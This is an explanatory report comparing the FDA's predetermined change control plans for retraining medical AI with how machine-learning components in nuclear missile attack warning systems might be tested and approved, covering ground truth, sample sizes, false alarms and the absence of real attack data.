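# Why medical predetermined change control plans transfer poorly to nuclear attack warning

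## What is being compared: pre-approved changes to medical AI and changes to attack warning software

A predetermined change control plan (from here on, a change plan) is a document that the maker of an AI medical device submits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. It lists the changes the maker expects to make later, such as retraining on new data. It also sets out the tests each new version must pass and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. Change plans are meant for learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The FDA normally authorises a single version of a product based on evidence about that version, but learned components rarely stay fixed for long. For example, a hospital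 buys a new scanner, its images differ slightly from the old ones, accuracy drops, and the maker retrains the software to restore it. The regulator has never examined the retrained version. Without a change plan, the maker must either apply again for each significant retraining or leave a worsening version in use.

The operators of nuclear attack warning systems may soon have the same problem. These systems are networks of satellites, radars and command centres that a nuclear-armed state uses to try to detect a missile attack early enough to act before the warheads land. Software already sorts the signals in them. If some of that software uses machine learning, now or in the future, somebody has to decide whether each retrained version may go into service, and on what evidence. Filling in the FDA's template for such a component can show how much of the template depends on conditions that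 hold in hospitals but not in attack warning.

### From the satellite to the conference

Much of the public detail about the American warning chain comes from a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). He cautions that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it but considers the basic architecture still relevant.

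A warning begins when infrared satellites detect the plume from a missile's burning rocket motor, within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. A control station at Buckley, in Colorado, combines the satellites' data into an event report. When the motor burns out, the missile coasts and the bright infrared signal disappears. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track it to determine where it is heading. Radar confirmation comes later than the infrared report because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon.

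Reports from both kinds of sensor then go to a group of officers in what Strategic Command calls the Missile and Space Domain. If the data lines fail, the sensor crews pass their reports by voice in a set format. The officers correlate the reports, work out the characteristics of the event and make a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command. The NORAD commander assesses whether North America is under attack and warns both governments. If the responsible command cannot make the assessment, the commander of Strategic Command takes it over. Officers from the domain also take part in the National Event and National Threat conferences, through which the assessment goes up towards national leaders.

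In the 1980s these conferences escalated in stages, and most events did not get past the early ones. Hayes reproduces counts from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School study, which show that routine missile display conferences had more than doubled since the late 1970s and conferences to evaluate a possible threat had risen four-fold. Only six events led to a threat assessment conference. He found no comparable public figures for the present.

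Detection, radar confirmation, assessment, conference, decision and the transmission of any order must all happen before an intercontinental missile arrives, and one can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts the president's share of that time at tens of minutes at best, and perhaps much less. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there are only minutes for launch on warning, in which a state fires its own missiles before the incoming warheads detonate.

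### Detecting a launch and assessing an attack

Strategic Command gives the warning system three roles. Detection means picking out a real event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using direction, location and similar features to decide which of those events threaten American interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Attack assessment, which goes beyond these roles, is a commander's judgement that the launches are an attack.

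Whether a rocket took off is a physical fact that others can usually check afterwards. The launching state may announce a satellite launch, other sensors track the object, and journalists report where a missile fell. To decide whether the launch is an attack, the commander also has to judge the rocket's destination and purpose. In its first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead, so the commander has to consider the trajectory, the number of launches and any intelligence about the state responsible.

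Missile launches and nuclear missile attacks on North America differ even more in how often they happen. Hayes, drawing on a 2025 video programme about the Buckley station, puts the typical volume of an uneventful shift there at six to twenty missiles, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. No one has ever attacked North America with nuclear missiles. Developers would therefore have real launches every day for training a learned launch detector, but no real attacks for training a learned attack assessor.

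The two tasks are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Discrimination falls between them. Software that predicts an impact point only extends a trajectory, but a commander who sees that the point is in Nebraska rather than the Pacific already has most of an attack assessment.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the rarity of fires

Engineers and doctors describe detectors in the same terms, which household smoke alarms can illustrate. Suppose a block of 1,000 flats has ten real fires in a year and the alarms sound in nine of them. Their sensitivity, the share of real events that a detector reports, is 90 per cent. If burnt toast also sets off each alarm once a year on average, the false alarm rate, which is how often a detector reports an event that did not occur, is one per alarm per year. For medical tests, doctors more often count false alarms per patient examined.

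A tenant who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that there is a fire. This probability is called the positive predictive value. In a year the block has 1,009 alarms, nine of them real, so the value is a little under 1 per cent. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among the cases or periods that the detector examines. If the block had a hundred fires a year, the same detectors would produce 90 true alarms out of 1,090, and the value would be about 8 per cent.

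Calculating any of these figures requires knowing the ground truth, meaning what was actually happening when the detector gave its output. In a flat, someone can find this out by walking to the kitchen and looking.

A smoke alarm made sensitive enough to catch more fires will also go off more often for burnt toast. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, Strategic Command concedes that its sensors have the same problem. Operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Strategic Command also sets the balance differently for different users. For short-range missiles that threaten troops in a region, commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which sends reports as fast as possible and accepts that more of them will be false. For strategic warning, which informs nuclear decisions, the instruction allows "little room for error". The same satellites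 and the same station at Buckley supply both kinds of warning. A launch detector therefore cannot have a single correct pass mark, because the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on who receives the alarm and what they may do about it.

The tenants could also fit a heat sensor next to the smoke sensor and call the fire brigade only when both respond, because toast makes smoke without heating the ceiling much. In attack warning, this practice is called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, must both confirm the attack. Solar glare can mislead an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo. A second satellite that observes the same plume from a different angle improves estimates of the missile's position and type, but it doesn't provide the same check because both satellites depend on infrared.

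### What is publicly known about AI in warning

Statements about AI in nuclear warning are easy to misread because the term covers two very different kinds of software, rule-based programs and machine learning. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan policy organisation, held an unclassified workshop with thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), records a broad understanding among them that AI already operates in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The AI it describes in more detail is "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote, and its example is software that fuses data from several command centres for tactical early warning. The report says only that the United States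 is "likely" to be exploring machine learning.

In a background paper for the same workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson write that AI in this field generally refers to systems that learn from data. They also write that the US military has for years used narrow AI tools to process signals intelligence and early warning. Together, the two passages leave it unclear whether the American warning chain includes a learned component today.

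Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he considered its spread into neighbouring systems all but certain. The two accounts contradict each other only if "AI" and "directly" mean the same thing in both. Most likely, rule-based fusion has long been in service and learned components in strategic warning are, at most, in development. A change plan would do little for rule-based software, which stays the same until someone rewrites it, so the comparison with medicine mostly concerns learned software that is not yet in service.

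General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. He also promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use, which surely includes attack warning. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) quotes his statement at length (its author is Peter L. Hays of George Washington University, not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute).

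When officers give examples, however, they seldom mention detecting missiles. At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, and Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of maintenance and cybersecurity. Neuman also cautioned that if someone has corrupted the data that go into an AI system, its operators have no way of knowing whether the output is right. That concern applies fully to attack warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to fuse sensor data in strategic warning, reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They present this as an assumption drawn from official priorities and hints. The assumption is sensible, but it does not show that such a system is in use.

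*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom, surveys Chinese research that is much closer to the detector itself. Engineers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what triggers false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Other researchers with military affiliations have built models that combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one assessment. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time to decide, which would let China keep a fast response without adding procedural checks that slow it down.

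Fusion makes errors in one sensor matter less and keeps the system working when a sensor fails. But it can undercut dual phenomenology. Once a model has merged infrared and radar data into a single confidence figure, an operator may be unable to tell whether two sensors reported a missile or one reported it very strongly. A designer could avoid this by running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, and Richter and Tom would take such a design as a sign that China keeps the safeguard. They think China probably does not, but grant that outsiders cannot say so with high confidence. Their evidence is mostly journal articles and military textbooks, which are a good guide to what researchers find promising but not to what the Chinese armed forces have installed.

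The American record has large gaps too. In the released copy of the 2011 instruction, censors removed the ten measures analysts use to judge theatre warning and the details of how warning would continue if both main processing sites failed. Hayes knows of no public data on how many events the warning centres now examine and dismiss each day. Without that count, outsiders cannot calculate the present system's false alarm rate, so they cannot say what rate a learned component would have to beat.

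### Why warning software has to change, and how changes get approval now

A warning system would lose value if its operators did not update it as threats changed. For example, in 1957 the United States and Canada completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile, which, as Cortino and Murphy recount, those radars could not detect. The radars built to detect missiles were not complete until 1961.

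Today the list of changes is longer. Hays points to Russia's hypersonic glide vehicles, anti-satellite weapons, and the replacement of analogue equipment with digital. Hayes doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. According to Richter and Tom, cruise missiles give off far less infrared than a ballistic missile's plume. New satellites and ground stations produce data with different noise from the old ones. Detectors also have to pick out a launch from among more launches, more aircraft and many more objects in orbit than in the 1980s.

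Each of these affects a learned component as the hospital's new scanner did, by making the incoming data drift away from the data it was trained on. Wolfsthal and Stephenson note that AI systems often struggle in this situation. The remedy is to retrain the component, and someone then has to approve the result.

Strategic Command already controls such changes tightly. It certifies the satellites' data for use in warning, and a missile warning office uses operations review boards and configuration control boards to keep what the instruction calls "strict control" over the system's architecture and procedures. Hayes thinks the purpose is to prevent uncoordinated changes. As far as the released text shows, the office reviews changes as they arise, roughly as the FDA did before change plans.

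Advance approval would appeal to the people who run this arrangement. A new missile or a new source of clutter may appear in the middle of a crisis, when waiting for the board and rushing it are both dangerous. If the board had agreed the tests before the crisis, engineers could retrain, test and release an update within days, and the written standard would make it harder for a commander to approve a weak version. Saltini and colleagues stress that the American and Russian systems must be modernised with no downtime, which also favours small changes on agreed terms over rare large ones.

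Nuclear forces also use pass marks fixed in advance. In a second study, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examines Strategic Command's June 2020 rules for testing nuclear weapons and the procedures crews use to receive and carry out a launch order. Under these rules, the armed services must run enough tests every year to detect, at a given level of confidence, whether a weapon's reliability has fallen by a given amount since the year before. This resembles a non-inferiority margin in medical statistics, which is the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one. The numbers and most of the document are secret, according to the note on the partial release, U.S. Strategic Command's *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025). The method works for missiles because the services can take one from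 the force and fire it.

The instruction does not cover warning sensors, and Hayes argues that its measures would not suit AI anyway. He would add detection accuracy, false positive and false negative rates, robustness against inputs manipulated by an adversary, and the timing of the exchange between human and machine. He allows that Strategic Command may have revised the rules since 2020. He also shows that a good figure for one part of a system can mislead people about the whole. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and acts on a valid order 85 per cent of the time, the chance that both go right is 76.5 per cent, but the planners' formula for the probability that a weapon arrives includes only the missile's figure. An excellent test score for a launch detector could mislead in the same way, because it leaves out the radar crews, the officers who correlate reports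 and the commander.

Hayes's deeper worry comes from a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US secretary of defence, who argued that the performance of a command network under nuclear attack depends on too many assumptions for any single probability to mean much. Hayes therefore thinks precise-looking scores may do harm by giving leaders more confidence than the tests can support. This concern does not rule out a pass mark for a narrow task such as telling a rocket plume from solar glare, where engineers can count right and wrong answers, but it is a strong reason not to set one for the warning system as a whole.

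Nobody appears to have proposed using the FDA's change plan for attack warning. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to extend AI in nuclear command. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, but this principle does not specify how to test for compliance. The comparison with medicine is therefore hypothetical, and to make it fair, this report considers a learned classifier that identifies launches in infrared data. Engineers retrain the classifier as sensors, missiles and clutter change, while officers alone make the attack assessment.

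## How a medical change plan approves a future update

The FDA proposed change plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper about medical software that learns from data. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C, which covers all medical devices, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance for devices in general as unfinished.

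The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which came out on 18 August 2025 according to the National Law Review. It replaced the 2024 edition under the same title. The differences seem to be small. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, a consultancy's newsletter, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, describe the same parts, the same rule for departures from a plan and the same six examples as in 2024. The more detailed 2024 wording is therefore still a good guide to what the agency wants.

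The FDA's Jessica Paulsen told manufacturers at a webinar that change plans are "a fully optional mechanism" (FDA, *Final Guidance*, webinar transcript, 2025). But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it.

### What the maker submits

A change plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the maker expects to make. The modification protocol specifies how the maker will develop, test and release each one. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. If the FDA cannot accept the plan, it may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

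One of the FDA's six examples is an alarm for intensive care. The software receives a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen readings from the bedside monitor. A learned component looks for patterns that occur when the patient starts to become unstable, and if it finds them, an alarm calls the staff. The maker wants to retrain the component on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. The plan also sets a non-inferiority margin for sensitivity so that the retrained component doesn't miss many more deteriorations.

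### Which changes can go into a plan

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, and that each be specific and possible to verify and validate. In engineering, verification means checking that software meets its written specification, and validation means checking that the device does its job for the people who use it. "Retrain on more data from the same signals, lower the false alarm rate and keep sensitivity within the margin" qualifies because the maker can measure each part. "Improve the model as new data arrive" is too vague, because nobody could say beforehand which result would prove that the maker had done it.

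This condition matters most because the FDA will not examine the retrained version before its release and has to judge the test instead. Without a convincing test, the FDA has no basis for approving the update in advance.

Changes that may qualify include better performance on the same kind of input, compatibility with new sources of that input, and better performance for a particular group of patients within the population the FDA originally approved the device for. The device must keep its intended use. For example, the maker of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification in the plan. The maker could not switch the software to heat-sensing cameras that the plan does not mention, or offer it to patients instead of to their doctors.

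This restriction applies even when the software performs well. In another of the FDA's examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker trains it to find collapsed lungs as well, and it is equally accurate at both tasks. The maker still needs a new application because the plan did not cover collapsed lungs. Similarly, if retraining happens to enable the intensive-care alarm to predict instability before onset, the maker cannot advertise that ability under the existing plan, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

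The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. The FDA considers these updates more complex and suggests that makers limit how much they can change the device.

### The modification protocol

The modification protocol has four components, and the FDA wants the maker to address all of them for every change on the list.

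Data management comes first because the other components depend on it. The maker of the alarm has to explain which patients' records it will collect, from how many hospitals, and how it will divide them between training and testing. It also has to choose a reference standard, the accepted method for establishing the ground truth for each test case. This could be a panel of intensive-care doctors who review each record and decide whether and when the patient became unstable. The FDA asks how many doctors will take part, what information they will have, how the maker will settle disagreements, and whether the doctors' errors are likely to coincide with the software's. If both tend to overlook the same kind of deterioration, the test will not count those cases as misses, and the measured sensitivity will be too high.

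The developers must not have access to the test records while they train the software. These records should generally come from different hospitals than the training records, so that a good score does not merely reflect one ward's practices.

For retraining, the maker names the parts of the software that may change and the event that starts the process, such as a set date, a certain amount of new data, or a measurable drift in incoming data. The maker also explains how it will detect overfitting, where a model becomes very accurate on its training examples but not on new ones.

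The performance evaluation contains the measurements, pass marks and statistical methods, which the maker fixes in advance. It must cover more than the feature the maker is trying to improve. An update could easily reduce false alarms by making the alarm sound less often, so the maker must also test sensitivity.

Finally, the maker's update procedures cover how hospitals will receive the new version, how staff will learn what has changed, and how someone will check that the alarm still sounds after installation. They also include post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how the device performs in real use. The FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria for going back to the previous version if the device performs worse than expected.

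### How many deteriorations the test needs

The FDA's description of the alarm uses the letters y and z where a real plan would give a baseline sensitivity and a margin, so all the figures below are invented. Suppose the original version detects 90 per cent of deteriorations and the margin is 5 percentage points. The test should give a version that is really 5 points worse only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing (the one-sided error), and a version that is really as good as the original a 90 per cent chance (the power).

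If the maker tests the two versions on separate groups of patients, the usual approximation for the number of real deteriorations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 760

The values 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5 per cent error rate and the 90 per cent power. The middle terms reflect how much a measured sensitivity varies by chance when the true value is 90 per cent. The calculation divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases.

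Much of that chance variation comes from the patients, since one group may happen to contain more cases that are hard to detect. The maker can remove it by running both versions on the same recorded signals. On most cases the two versions will agree, and those cases reveal nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If the versions disagree on 6 per cent of deteriorations, the number falls to

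n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.06 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 250

This saving depends on the two versions being similar. If retraining changed the software so much that its misses were unrelated to the old version's, the two would disagree on 18 per cent of cases and the test would again need about 760 cases.

A network of hospitals with 20 deteriorations a day would record 250 in about 13 days. With separate groups, it would need 1,520 in total, which would take eleven weeks. Training also needs cases, so the wait would be longer, but the maker could still expect to finish within months.

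Suppose the test includes 252 deteriorations, of which the old version detects 227 and the new version detects 224. The old version alone detects nine, and the new version alone detects six. The measured loss is 1.2 percentage points, but that figure could be too low by chance, so the maker has to show that a loss of more than 5 points is unlikely. The maker calculates a confidence interval for the loss, and its upper end is 4.2 points, so the new version passes. If the split had been eleven to four, the measured loss would have been only 2.8 points, but the upper end would have been 5.8 points and the new version would have failed.

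The new version also has to produce fewer false alarms, which takes much less time to show. Suppose the network has 300 monitored beds, and retraining cuts false alarms from 50 to 40 per 100 patient-days. With the same error and power, the test needs about 950 patient-days for each version, which the network accumulates in a little over three days. The test would actually take somewhat longer, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same patients, for instance when a sensor is loose. The length of the whole evaluation still depends on how long it takes to observe enough real deteriorations.

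With these figures, the network would have 30 fewer false alarms a day, 120 instead of 150, but a sensitivity 5 points lower would mean one more missed deterioration every day. Whether that margin is acceptable depends on what happens to a patient whose deterioration is missed and how soon a nurse would notice anyway. No statistical formula can settle this, and the FDA asks makers to explain the clinical reasoning behind their pass marks.

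An average can also hide a serious loss in a small group. If one patient in ten has a pacemaker, a test with 250 deteriorations will include about 25 from these patients, far too few to rule out a 5-point loss among them. Ruling it out would take about 250 deteriorations from pacemaker patients alone, which the network would need four months to record.

### How small losses add up

A margin that is reasonable for one update can be dangerous over a series of them. Suppose the maker compares each new version only with the one before it, and each version's true sensitivity is 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's. If the two versions are tested on the same 250 cases and disagree on 6 per cent of them, the new one has about a 74 per cent chance of passing. If five such updates pass, sensitivity falls from 90 to 85 per cent. Statisticians call this problem biocreep when it occurs in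 drug trials.

The FDA therefore wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The table shows how the chances differ, assuming for simplicity that disagreement stays at 6 per cent.

| Update | True sensitivity | Chance of passing against the last version | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 49% |
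| 3 | 87% | 74% | 25% |
| 4 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| 5 | 85% | 74% | 2.5% |

The comparison with the original limits the total loss but is not enough by itself. If several good updates have raised sensitivity to 94 per cent and the next version falls back to 89, that version is only 1 point below the original and will probably pass. But hospital staff used to the better version would suddenly have an alarm that misses almost twice as many deteriorations. The comparison with the last version would probably stop that release.

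Both comparisons can still allow a large drop in sensitivity if the incoming data have changed. Suppose hospitals buy new monitors, and the original version detects only 82 per cent of deteriorations on them. A retrained version that detects 80 per cent would be within 5 points of the original on those monitors, but 10 points below the sensitivity the FDA approved. A fixed minimum would prevent this. The FDA uses one in its example of an imaging system for cancerous lesions, where the maker may speed up detection only if accuracy does not fall below a level stated in the plan.

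Many devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If that older device had a change plan, section 515C requires the maker to compare its new product with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, one product's accumulated losses could become the starting point for the next. The maker can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

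### When a test fails or the maker departs from the plan

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a new version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the result and not release that change. The existing version stays in use. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file.

This restriction on repeating tests matters because retraining is easy. Suppose a maker produced 20 candidate versions, each 5 points worse than the original, and tested each on fresh cases. Each version would have a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance of at least one passing would be about 40 per cent. Reusing the same test cases causes a different problem, because developers gradually learn which changes improve results on those cases. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

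A maker departs from the plan if it releases a version that failed a test, or if it makes a listed change by a different method. The FDA gives an example of the latter in which the maker of ventilator software had to switch to another reference standard. In most such cases the maker needs a new application before it can release the change. If it releases the change without one, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

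The FDA expects most changes to a plan to require a new application, so the maker cannot rewrite the plan at will. This makes plans rigid, and a plan does not help with a change the maker failed to foresee. But if the maker could revise the plan whenever a test went badly, the FDA would have little reason to approve anything in advance.

### What is known about plans in use

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) mentions the "burgeoning global adoption" of change plans. An international forum of device regulators has since published its own guidance on plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Neither fact is evidence that updates under such plans have been safe.

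The FDA writes that most of the applications with plans it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, but its guidance gives no count and doesn't report how real updates turned out. All six of its examples are hypothetical, and in none of them does a retrained version miss its pass mark. The examples explain the rules well, but they can't show how often makers fail their own tests or whether versions that pass perform as well in hospitals.

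The design of these plans also makes such evidence hard to collect. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes and the tests, so a researcher could count the plans. When the maker releases an update, the labelling should describe what changed and how the device now performs, but the detailed test records stay in the maker's quality system. If the maker later files another application, it summarises the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. An outsider would therefore find some trace of the updates that passed but probably none of those that failed. Because published results are so scarce, anyone who cites medicine as proof that advance approval works is relying mainly on the logic of the scheme.

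### Why the scheme suits an intensive-care alarm

The alarm's maker can write a convincing test because its situation meets four conditions that the FDA's template cannot supply.

- **The events have labels.** Patients really do deteriorate, and doctors can go back to the records and agree on most of the cases. Their judgement isn't perfect. If a nurse responds to an alarm and treats the patient in time, the record may show no deterioration, and a correct alarm can look false. But the doctors can examine the treatment as well as the signals, and the maker can estimate how often they disagree.

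- **There are enough events.** At 20 deteriorations a day, the maker can collect 250 for one update and a fresh 250 for the next. With one a month, the same test would take 21 years.

- **The patients do not react to the test.** Heart failure does not take a different form because a company has retrained its software. Conditions in hospitals do change, as new monitors and treatments arrive and staff come to rely on the alarm, but nobody makes these changes in order to defeat it. The FDA does ask makers to protect their data from malicious tampering and to manage cybersecurity risks. The attacker it has in mind breaks into the system; a patient who disguises a deterioration does not come into it.

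- **The outcomes become visible after release.** If the new version misses a deterioration, staff will usually find out within hours because the patient gets worse. Medical monitoring has weaknesses of its own, but the maker can compare alarms with outcomes and return to the old version after a limited number of errors. The FDA is considering whether to depend on such evidence even more. In a discussion paper of August 2026, it raised the possibility of accepting greater uncertainty before the release of generative AI devices and relying more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

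## Finding labelled data when no attack has been recorded

To complete the data management part of a change plan, the engineers of a warning detector would have to answer the same questions as the maker of the intensive-care alarm: where the cases come from, how to establish the truth about each one, whether they resemble real use, and how to keep test cases apart from training cases. The engineers could answer most of these questions well for a detector that only identifies launches. They would have more trouble if the software also had to name the type of missile, and much more if it had to judge whether North America was under attack.

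Officers now make the attack assessment, but it belongs in the comparison because a designer could easily end up letting software make it. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a radar operator decides whether a missile is there, whereas an algorithm doing the same job may instead report whether an attack is in progress.

### Where the cases would come from

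Missile and rocket launches are common. In July 2025 Lieutenant General David Miller, the head of the Space Force's operations command, said that its missile warning crews had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years (Buckley Space Force Base, 2025). The Russian defence ministry counted more than 1,300 launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in the first nine months of 2025 (www1.ru, 2025). At that rate Russia would count about 3,400 in two years, which fits the American figure, although the two countries may count different things. Neither total shows how many were tests, space launches or attacks.

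Falcone and colleagues write that missile launches are too infrequent to train machine learning easily. This is true of the intercontinental missiles that would carry out a nuclear attack, some of which have flown only a few times, but not of missiles in general.

Some of the recorded launches are real attacks. The BBC's *Sparring in space*, based on a visit to the Buckley base, says the United States likely warns Kyiv of Russian strikes, though the United States will not confirm it. Iran attacked Israel with missiles twice in 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American warning crews changed their training, procedures and equipment after the first attack and used the improvements during the second. Real attacks therefore already lead to updates, and later attacks show how well those updates perform.

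The table lists the available kinds of data and what each could contribute to the three tasks.

| Data | Launch detection | Missile typing | Attack assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | Real launches, many with a known time and place | Good for types that fly often, poor for new ones | Examples of "no attack" only |
| Space launches | Real launches, usually announced | Examples of rockets that are not missiles | Examples of "no attack" only |
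| Conventional attacks in recent wars | Real launches, often many at once | Good for the missiles used, mostly of shorter range | Real attacks, but on other countries and during open war |
| Natural clutter | Examples of "no launch" | Little use | Examples of "no attack" only |
| Exercises | Little use, because no sensor observes a launch | Little use | Practice for staff |
| Simulations | Useful where engineers can check the physics | Useful if engineers know the missile's design | Examples of what the builders think an attack would be |

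In November 1979, exercise data reached NORAD's live displays by mistake, and for some minutes officers saw what looked like a large Soviet attack. The exercise clearly matched what they expected an attack to look like, but that is not evidence that it matched Soviet plans.

### How to establish what really happened

To confirm a launch, the engineers need evidence from a source other than the infrared satellite, such as a radar track or a public announcement. They can get this for many launches, and for American tests they know the exact second of ignition.

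The warning system's own archive may contain mainly the events that the present detector noticed, so testing a retrained version on it could overstate that version's sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 missiles take off in a year and the archive holds the 950 that the present detector reported. If the retrained version finds 940 of those and none of the other 50, its measured sensitivity is 98.9 per cent, but its true sensitivity is 94 per cent. To avoid this error, the engineers would have to list the launches using other sources first and then look up the matching infrared data.

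Labels for missile types are less certain. When a foreign state tests a new missile, analysts infer its type from its flight, from photographs and sometimes from the same infrared signal that the software receives. If they rely on that signal, both they and the software may mistake the new missile for an old one with a similar plume. Testing the software against the analysts' labels will then miss the error, as can happen when a panel of doctors supplies the labels.

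Every real launch so far has the same label for attack assessment, because none was part of a nuclear attack on North America. The engineers could therefore measure a learned attack assessor's false alarms by running it on years of real launches and counting how often it reported an attack. But they could not measure its sensitivity, and a program that always output "no attack" would get a perfect score.

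The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have included missile attacks whose outcomes can be checked on the ground. For regional warning, these cases might be enough to train and test software that predicts whether a missile threatens a particular base. They are a poor guide to strategic warning. During an Iranian salvo, nearly every missile that leaves Iran is part of the attack, so the software could learn to identify attacks from the place and date of launch alone. The NORAD commander might instead have to judge a single intercontinental missile launched in peacetime by a country that regularly tests such missiles.

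### Whether the cases resemble real use

The FDA asks whether the maker recorded its data with the same equipment and settings that the software will use, and how it will keep the data relevant as equipment changes. For a warning detector, older archives are less valuable because the equipment has changed. The scanning sensor on the current infrared satellites is three times as sensitive as its predecessor and revisits each area twice as often, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. Engineers can degrade new recordings to resemble old ones, but they cannot add detail that the old satellites never captured. Old recordings are therefore least useful for faint or brief plumes, where engineers most need examples. The next generation of satellites will create the same problem for today's recordings.

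Test launches also differ from attacks. A state usually tests one missile at a time, often from a known range and after warning ships and aircraft to stay away. In a large attack, hundreds of missiles might rise within minutes from silos, trucks and submarines, and the detector would have to separate overlapping plumes. Engineers can imitate the overlap by combining recordings of single launches, and can compare the result with real salvos from recent wars, up to the size of those salvos.

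Realistic artificial data is harder to generate for new missiles. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that recorded launch signatures exist but may need to be supplemented with data from physical models of rocket combustion when a missile is new or has rarely flown. Very little flight data exists for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre on the way to their target. Developers would need design information and an accurate flight model to generate artificial examples, and Hruby and Miller warn that such examples cannot replace large amounts of real data.

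If the additions are wrong or missing, the detector may fail on the missile used in a real attack. Falcone and colleagues give the example of software trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles, which then misclassifies a new North Korean one. This is a prediction, and there is little public evidence of how military classifiers perform outside their training conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described one relevant case, which Defense One reported in December 2021. An experimental Air Force target-recognition program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its own output indicated a success rate of about 90 per cent.

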